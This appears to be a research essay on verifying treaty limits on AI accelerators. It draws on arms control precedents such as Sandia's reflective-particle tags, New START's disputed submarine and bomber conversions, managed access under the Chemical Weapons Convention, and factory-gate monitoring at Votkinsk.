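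Suppose the host has altered five of ten copies, and the inspectors use one copy and take another home to study. The chance that they use an altered copy and take home an unaltered one is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. If they take three home, the host does best by altering only two copies, and its chance of cheating undetected falls to about 13%. These figures assume that the laboratory recognises any altered copy it receives.

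MacArthur and colleagues warn that the procedure can be cumbersome and expensive because both sides have to track every copy. Tolk adds that inspectors cannot take an instrument home for study after it has measured a sensitive object. For accelerators, a host might relax that rule if the instrument had been used only on cleared commercial boards.

### Very simple electronics

Kütt and Glaser tried to make the instrument easier to trust by building it around an Apple IIe, a home computer of the 1980s. Its 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors, and hobbyists have mapped the whole circuit. The chip has little capacity to run hidden software, and its designers could hardly have planted a back door for a warhead inspection decades later.

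They added two purpose-built cards to connect a radiation detector. The computer sorted the gamma rays into 12 energy bands and compared them with a stored template using

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ,

where Mᵢ is the measured count in band i and Tᵢ is the template's. A large total means a poor match. In 150 measurements of a cobalt-60 source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium-137 nearby, the scores of the two groups were clearly separate. At the count rate expected in an inspection, each measurement would take two or three minutes. The test used laboratory sources and not weapons, and the added cards would also need checking.

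An Apple IIe is too slow to exchange data with an accelerator at 50 gigabytes a second, but a fast instrument could count the data sent in ten seconds, and the Apple IIe could compare that count with the cap. It could also compare two aligned X-ray images of 4 million pixels each in about seven minutes, at 100 processor cycles per pixel. The inspectors would still have to trust the fast instrument or the X-ray detector that supplied the data.

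### Separate computers and parts that both sides can inspect

In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya argues that researchers should largely stop trying to build processors that two rival states can both trust. Even if a processor were sound, the chips that turn light from a fibre into bits could be compromised. Cankaya quotes a review of nuclear verification that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

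Cankaya would instead give each side its own trusted computer and control what passes between them with simple analogue parts. A fibre splitter, for example, can be two glass cores fused together, which both sides can inspect under a microscope. Another part, a data diode, lets light through in only one direction. If inspecting a part would destroy it, the two sides can replace it and take the original to a laboratory.

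A splitter gives the host a copy of the output from the inspectors' device, which the host checks against its own calculation. The device could still hide a message in the timing or colour of the light, so the host's equipment converts the signal to electricity and retransmits it as new light with altered timing. Another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the inspectors' device, so the inspectors can detect any change to the content.

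Cankaya designed this system to monitor workloads, but board tests could borrow a small part of it. The accelerator would send random-looking test data generated by a formula that both sides know, and a splitter would send a copy to each side's receiver to measure the speed. The host could also compare every bit with the formula's output to check that the inspectors' program was not sending out leftover secrets. This would suit the optical link leaving a pod. NVLink inside a server usually runs over copper, where splitting the signal could weaken it too much, so each side might have to run the test separately with its own receiver while the board stayed in the shared room.

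The inspectors' device could also leak information by failing on purpose. Cankaya notes that each deliberate fault can reveal one bit and wants the parties to agree on a maximum fault rate. The device could reveal a whole 256-bit encryption key with 256 faults, but a limit of five faults a year would make the leak negligible.

### Managed access

Chemical weapons inspectors already have rules for entering sensitive buildings. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state to request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state it suspects of a violation. The host and the inspectors then negotiate what the inspectors may see, an arrangement known as managed access. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* lists measures the host may take, including removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers and limiting chemical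 analysis to whether listed substances are present. The host may also tell inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all.

In return, the host must allow the greatest degree of access it can, and it may not use these protections to conceal a violation. If it refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern another way. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods and may not keep irrelevant information.

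An AI treaty could adopt most of this directly. The host would cover the racks except for the tags and ports, and log off every console. If it refused to let inspectors into a hall, it would have to bring out the boards they had selected and offer another way to check the cabling, such as a live video survey with sensitive equipment covered.

The convention's timetable is too slow for AI hardware, though. A host may take up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country to let them into the site, which is more than enough time to reload firmware or replace dozens of boards. There is also little evidence of how challenge inspections work in practice, because no state had requested one by 2021.

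### Checking machines without learning where they are

The convention also lets inspectors use location-finding equipment to confirm that they are at the right site. A military that wants to hide its computers from missiles could not accept this. For such cases, Harack and colleagues suggest putting a small data centre in an ordinary shipping container. Both sides would examine and seal it in a shared facility, and the host could then move it anywhere. Sensors would report over the host's own network, which would obscure the container's location. If contact stopped for longer than an agreed time, the host would have to bring the container back.

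Unlike sending individual boards to a neutral site, using the container keeps the servers, cables and any limiter together, so inspectors can check capped hardware for ways around the cap without visiting a base.

Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative and identify three problems. One is that the sensors might give away the container's location. A rival could set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and work out where the container is from when its sensors reacted. Seismic waves travel at roughly 6 kilometres a second, so a reading accurate to one second would locate the container to within about 6 kilometres along the wave's path. A container that reported only once an hour whether its seals were intact would reveal almost nothing this way. Harack and colleagues also suggest shielding and less precise sensors.

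Repairs are another difficulty, because each could require a trip back to the shared facility. At a 5% annual failure rate, a container with 144 accelerators would have about seven failures a year, so it would need spares, like any other sealed enclosure.

The last problem is that a military might refuse to provide detailed records of its computing, even in coded form. Such a refusal matters much less for capped machines, since inspectors need to know only that the cap and seals are intact. Harack and colleagues consider an agreement under which containers run finished models while training stays at large, known sites. A state that broke away from the agreement would put its training sites at risk of attack but keep many of its hidden machines, so a rival would have less reason to strike first.

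Inspectors could still choose containers at random and have the host bring them in. The host could undo an alteration during the trip, which might take days, so the inspectors would depend heavily on the seals and on sensors that recorded throughout.

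## What arms control learned from tags and converted weapons

American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors checked each other's missiles and bombers for most of the period from 1988 to 2020. They had to recognise individual objects among many identical ones and confirm that a weapon could no longer do something it was built to do. Inspectors of capped accelerators would face the same two problems.

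### Turning a limit into a ban

A total ban is easier to verify than a numerical limit because a single sighting of a banned missile proves a violation. If a treaty allows 1,000 missiles, an inspector who sees one cannot tell whether it is the 400th or the 1,001st. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, explained how tags solve this problem. The parties make and attach one tag for each weapon the treaty allows. Any weapon without a valid tag is then illegal, so nobody has to count the others.

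Suppose inspectors find 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at a second in June and 50 at a third in December. The owner might have 120 missiles, or only 50 that move around. Visiting every site at once would give the total, but would also reveal where all the missiles were. With tags, inspectors only have to check whether each missile they find has one.

Even a thin search then works fairly well. In an example from Fetter and Garwin, a state hides 100 untagged missiles in an area where it also keeps legal ones. Each inspection covers 1% of the area and has a 20% chance of finding any given missile there. The chance that one inspection finds at least one untagged missile is

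1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.2)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

Eight inspections over two years raise it to 80%, however many missiles the treaty allows.

A treaty that exempted a limited number of capped accelerators could use the same method, issuing one tag for each exempt device. An untagged board at an exempt site would itself be a violation. But a tag shows only that inspectors once accepted the board, so they would still have to check that its cap was intact.

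Fetter and Garwin list nine requirements for a tag. The host must be unable to copy it, move it to another weapon or make a tag reader accept a tag that is somewhere else. The tag must not help an enemy find the weapon or collect other secrets. It must also rarely give false alarms, survive rough conditions, have no effect on the weapon's performance and cost at most a few per cent of the weapon's price. For a $30,000 accelerator, 3% would be $900, far more than a spot of glitter varnish costs.

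A tag on a tank's fender is useless, because the crew can unbolt the fender and fit it to one tank after another. Fetter and Garwin would instead put the tag on the turret, which is hard to swap and makes up much of the tank's value.

Tags cannot reveal a hidden stockpile, but they keep its weapons out of declared factories and repair shops, so the owner has to build a second, secret set of these facilities. That is hard to do for missiles but easier for accelerators, which need only a building with power, cooling and a few technicians.

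The other limit is that a host with an untagged missile would probably delay or refuse the inspection. Other governments might then accept only an untagged missile as proof of a violation, and never see one. This is another reason for a treaty to count a refusal against the host.

### Sandia's reflective-particle tag

The best-developed tag of that period came from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. *Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and McCann, 1994), a report for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, describes how it worked. An inspector coated a small area of the weapon with clear acrylic containing flakes of micaceous hematite, a shiny iron oxide. As with glitter varnish, the tilt of each flake mattered as well as its position, so the tag reader lit the spot from 20 angles and took a picture each time.

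A computer calculated how closely the new pictures matched the originals. Engineers set the threshold on a later reading device, which also worked with other tags, so that the chance of rejecting a genuine tag, or of accepting the wrong one, was below one in a million. At that rate, a site with 10,000 accelerators would have one false alarm in about 100 rounds of checking every accelerator. The figure does not cover deliberate forgery, but according to Tolk (1992), in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, Sandia designed the tag to resist copying and transfer even after years in a determined adversary's hands.

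American officials showed the tag to the Soviet delegation in 1989, during the negotiations for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). Fetter and Garwin had suggested spending about $10 million to demonstrate such technology, and the agency's contract for testing tags and seals eventually had a ceiling of $11 million. The contract paid for ten industrial prototypes of the particle-tag system, and the agency then put them in an archive. Hill and colleagues considered the system fit for field use with minor changes.

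Several rival tags did worse. An ultrasonic scanner that read the internal structure of fibreglass missile casings rejected genuine samples too often because the operator had to position it so precisely. A tag made of diodes changed its response with temperature. Both faults would be serious in a hot, crowded server. Sandia's tag also had a practical drawback, because the reader had to dock with it. Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues describe later work to remove that limitation in *Development of a Non-contact Reader System for Reflective Particle Tags*.

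### Why the treaties used serial numbers

START, signed in 1991, had each side mark its own missiles instead of using Sandia's tag or any other foreign tag. An annex to the treaty, the State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, defines an identifier as a production number that the owner applies "using its own technology". Only missiles for mobile launchers, which were the hardest to count by satellite, needed one. They were a small part of the 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers that the treaty allowed each side, according to the State Department's *START Treaty*.

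For a new missile stored in a canister, the annex required one number on the canister and another on the missile's first stage, and the owner had to declare which numbers belonged together. An accelerator registry could pair each chip with its board in the same way.

New START, which took effect in 2011, extended the identifiers to every long-range missile and heavy bomber, but each side still chose and applied its own. The United States planned to use its bombers' tail numbers. *New START ABA*, the official American article-by-article analysis, explains that negotiators wanted flexibility and low cost, and that a method suited to one side might not suit the other.

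A number that anyone can paint on a second missile fails Fetter and Garwin's first requirement. It was probably good enough because inspectors never relied on it alone. Each side could have at most 800 launchers and bombers, had to report changes within five days, and could receive 18 inspections a year. According to the Arms Control Association, by February 2018 the two sides had exchanged more than 14,700 notifications and carried out 252 inspections, the maximum allowed over seven years. To use a duplicate number, a host would have had to keep two large missiles from ever appearing in the wrong places. A duplicate accelerator would be much easier to hide because it fits in a cupboard.

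The number of exempt accelerators might be closer to the number of weapons covered by the treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. While states were still negotiating that treaty, Fetter and Garwin proposed in *Tags* (1990) that the more than 140,000 weapons it might cover in 21 countries be tagged. An August 1991 assessment, summarised by Hill and colleagues, rejected tagging most weapons in working units as impractical and probably impossible to negotiate. It recommended tagging combat aircraft and attack helicopters, and tracking serial numbers only when a state destroyed, converted or reclassified a weapon. Accelerators are easier to tag than tanks in one respect, because they stay in racks indoors.

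A host may also refuse to let foreigners attach anything to a sensitive object. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* revisits the Buddy Tag, a Sandia idea from the early 1990s, which stays separate from the weapon. In a short-notice inspection, the host must present one tag for every weapon at the site. Each tag must detect whether it has been moved recently, or the host could rush in spares from elsewhere. A military could keep similar tags beside its racks without attaching anything to its boards. The tags would enforce a limit on the number of boards, but inspectors could not use them to identify a particular board and match it to its baseline.

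### Differences that a satellite could see

When a treaty treated versions of the same weapon differently, each side had to be able to tell them apart. The SALT II treaty of 1979 counted bombers with long-range cruise missiles separately from other bombers. It relied on "functionally related observable differences", visible features that show whether an aircraft can perform a certain mission. An aircraft without bomb-bay doors, for example, cannot drop bombs from a bay. The treaty never entered into force, but the United States and the Soviet Union both said they would respect its limits, and the United States broadly did so until 1986.

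Some differences were only labels. The US Air Force fitted B-52G bombers that carried cruise missiles with rounded fairings where the wings met the fuselage, so that Soviet satellites could recognise the bombers. A bomber without the fairings could in principle have carried the same missiles.

A capped accelerator could have either kind of difference. The maker could leave out the connector for the fast link, or it could disable the link with a fuse and paint the heat sink red to show that the accelerator is capped. Treaty designers should prefer the missing connector because inspectors can see that cap directly, whereas with the fuse they can see only the paint.

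### The dispute over converted weapons

New START's conversion rules are the closest precedent for a capability cap. An owner could remove a launcher or bomber from the treaty's count by making it incapable of using nuclear weapons, and the other side had to be able to confirm the result. The owner could follow a listed procedure or devise a new one. The other side could ask questions about a new procedure and request a demonstration, but the owner could use it without waiting for approval.

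The owner had to exhibit the first converted item of each type. Each later one was open to inspection for 30 days. A converted bomber had to stay at a viewing site during that time and could not fly.

The United States converted four missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines, 56 in all. *New START controversies* (Podvig, 2018) reports that workers removed the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolted the tube covers shut. On the B-52H bombers, according to a Russian letter quoted in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable*, they removed a switch and connection box needed for nuclear weapons, fitted a plate to block the switch, took out cable connectors and capped the loose wires.

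When the treaty's limits took effect in February 2018, the United States declared 800 launchers and bombers, the maximum allowed. Russia replied that it could not confirm the conversion of the 56 tubes and 41 B-52Hs. Counting those 97 would have raised the American total to 897. Russia also objected that the United States had left out four training silos, which Washington said could not launch anything. TASS (2018) reported that in October 2018 the Russian foreign ministry was still saying of the declared reductions, "We cannot verify that."

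According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States replied that New START did not require conversions to be irreversible and that these conversions had followed rules Russia had accepted. Podvig adds that Russia could inspect the tubes for as long as the treaty lasted.

Podvig at first thought Russia probably had a point and suggested pouring concrete into the tubes. He then noted that the protocol allowed a choice of procedures, such as making the tube too small for a missile or removing the gas generator, which weakened Russia's case. He also understood that the treaty lacked more specific procedures partly because Russia had complained about the cost of conversions under START. The two sides had accepted cheaper conversions that gave less assurance.

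TWZ's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt* reports that even after seeing one converted bomber, Russia objected that it was hard to verify the same changes on the other 40 and that the United States could quickly reinstall the equipment.

Later American statements support the claim that the conversion was reversible. In 2024 the Air Force estimated that restoring about 30 bombers would cost $4.5 million, or $150,000 each, and an official called the work "relatively easy" (Air Force Times, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*, 2024). The work would still have taken until 2029 because the Air Force planned to do it during scheduled maintenance. Russia's higher count of 41 may include aircraft in storage.

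The treaty expired before the two sides resolved the dispute. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia later blocked them and called off a meeting of the commission that handled such complaints. In January 2023 the United States said it could not certify that Russia was complying, according to the Arms Control Association. The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) says that the United States stopped providing updated data in March 2023 and stopped providing notifications that June.

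In September 2025, Russia offered to observe New START's limits for another year without verification (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). The United States had not responded when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Neither government appears to have announced a settlement over the converted weapons.

The Air Force then said it could make all 76 B-52s nuclear-capable if the president ordered it. The submarines' closed tubes seem to have stayed closed at first. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command still counted 20 tubes on each submarine, according to Defense One (2026).

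The American argument that Russia could always inspect was reasonable in 2018, but Russian inspectors could not visit for the treaty's last six years. A host with reversible caps on its accelerators could make the same argument and then stop admitting inspectors. An AI treaty should therefore specify how much time and work reversing a cap must take, and should end the exemption automatically if inspections stop for an agreed period, such as 60 days. Other states could then treat the accelerators as uncapped without proving that anyone had altered them.

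### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union could still build the longer-range SS-25, whose first stage looked like that of the banned SS-20. The Votkinsk factory had assembled both missiles.

The treaty therefore allowed up to 30 American inspectors to monitor the Votkinsk factory's gate around the clock for as long as 13 years. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. At Votkinsk the Americans could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a banned missile or its largest stage.

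The SS-25s left the plant in closed canisters, so the Americans installed CargoScan, an X-ray machine that could image a missile through its canister. The two sides restricted the image to part of the missile, which let the Americans measure enough of the second stage to distinguish an SS-25 from an SS-20 without seeing the whole design. The Americans could also have a few canisters opened each year. In March 1990, during a disagreement over how to operate the machine, the Soviet side took several missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them. The two governments then worked out the procedures.

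An X-ray of an accelerator could be just as narrow, showing only the connector and the traces behind it and not the rest of a custom military board. The Votkinsk dispute suggests that the parties should agree on the exact area, resolution and operating procedure, and test them together, before the first real inspection.

Gates work best where many objects have to pass through one place. Fetter and Garwin estimated that enclosing ten deployment areas for mobile missiles would take at least 2,000 kilometres of instrumented fence, at perhaps $1 million a kilometre. A factory needs far less fencing. Only a few plants assemble leading AI chips and their memory into packages, and inspectors there could tag and enrol capped devices before the host received them. If a host ordered 10,000 devices a year, inspectors would have to process about 40 each working day.

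The size rule would not work for accelerators, because one fits in a briefcase. Gate inspectors would have to search almost everything that left the factory, or rely on the factory's own production records. The factory might also be in a third country. Monitoring it would not cover accelerators already sold.

### Comparing weapons with accelerators

The table compares New START's converted weapons with accelerators that a treaty might exempt from workload monitoring.

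| | Converted weapons | Capped accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 97 in dispute, among hundreds on each side | Thousands at one site; about 20 million frontier AI chips worldwide, capped or not |
| Size | Submarine or bomber | Board that one person can carry |
| Visibility of the limit | Bolted tube cover; missing parts inside an aircraft | Missing connector visible; fuse or firmware lock invisible |
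| Time needed to reverse it | About three years for the planned bomber programme | Minutes for firmware; weeks or months for rewiring many boards |
| Service life | Decades | Often about five years |
| Owner | Armed forces | Mostly companies; armed forces for many exempt machines |

Tracking more items means more paperwork as well as more inspections. Under New START, the two countries together sent 14,700 notifications, or about 2,100 a year. If one country had 100,000 exempt accelerators and 5% failed each year, it would have to report 5,000 replacements a year. Software can process that many reports, but diplomats could not discuss every discrepancy as they did with missiles.

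The short life of accelerators makes one-time arrangements less useful. Inspectors who have seen a converted B-52H can use what they learned for decades, because the Air Force expects to fly the aircraft into the 2050s. If a site replaces its accelerators every five years, inspectors have to enrol a fifth of them annually and study each new model from scratch. The parties would need a standing technical body that could approve a new cap within months. They could also agree to keep the same limiter design through several generations of accelerator.

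Commercial ownership makes inspection harder in some ways and easier in others. A company can sell, lease or move its accelerators without asking the government that signed the treaty, so the government would need domestic laws requiring owners to keep records and admit inspectors. Inspections could also expose trade secrets and customers' data, which would add to the military objections. But a rival can buy a commercial accelerator and cut it open, which American inspectors could never do with an SS-25 missile.

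### What carries over

Like weapons under arms control treaties, each accelerator should have a unique identity, but it needs something stronger than the serial numbers used under New START. Sandia's particle tag is a good candidate because it is passive and reached the prototype stage. Like glitter varnish, it still needs a long trial on real boards, which should include skilled people trying to copy and move the tags.

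Agreeing on conversion procedures in advance is also worth copying. New START let an owner use a new procedure before the other side was satisfied with it, but an AI treaty should require approval first, because a disputed cap might be on thousands of boards before anyone discussed it. The agreed text should name the parts to remove, the speed a converted board may still reach, and the evidence inspectors will accept.

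The parties should likewise exhibit a reference board, and the maker should explain the cap while inspectors test it. The exhibited board might be the only one built that way, so an exhibition cannot replace random sampling.

An exhibition also has to demonstrate the property in dispute. In January 2019 Russia displayed the canister and launcher of its 9M729 missile, which the United States said had a range banned by the INF Treaty. American officials did not attend, arguing that a stationary display could not show how far the missile flew. The United States left the treaty that August. Showing inspectors an unpowered accelerator and a slide about its fuses would be similarly weak evidence of a capability cap.

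Much of the rest of arms control verification depended on the weapons being large and slow to change. Satellites cannot count accelerator boards inside a building. A 30-day viewing period is useless for a firmware lock that the host can remove once the period ends. A converted bomber had to qualify only once for exemption from counting, but inspectors would have to renew an accelerator's exemption regularly.

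### Objections to the analogy

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) makes a detailed case for learning from these treaties. Its author, Mauricio Baker, who also led the work on *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concludes that with two preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control managed. The first is to develop secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing private information. The second is to set up an initial, incomplete verification system that states could quickly extend if they wanted to.

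The first preparation covers most of what inspectors of capped accelerators still lack, so Baker's conclusion depends on solving their main technical problem. The history of tags shows why starting early matters. American researchers were studying tags for arms control by 1980 and had working prototypes around 1990, yet the treaty signed in 1991 used production numbers instead. Several generations of accelerators could be released and replaced over a similar period.

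A sceptic could also argue that nuclear treaties succeeded by avoiding the kind of inspection that caps require. They mostly counted large launchers and didn't look inside warheads. Under New START, a warhead was "a unit of account, not a physical item". Decades of work on information barriers produced no instrument that both sides accepted for classified warheads. A cap is inside the object, like the parts that made the B-52H conversions hard to confirm. This is a serious objection to firmware locks and fuses, but a weaker one to a missing connector or a separate limiter that both sides can take apart.

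Disputed accelerators could also matter more than the disputed tubes did. Podvig doubted that the tubes mattered much militarily, because the United States could add many warheads to its existing missiles with or without them. That may be partly why the treaty outlasted Russia's complaint by eight years. But a few thousand accelerators with a doubtful cap could be enough for a forbidden training run, so other states would have much less reason to leave the dispute unresolved.
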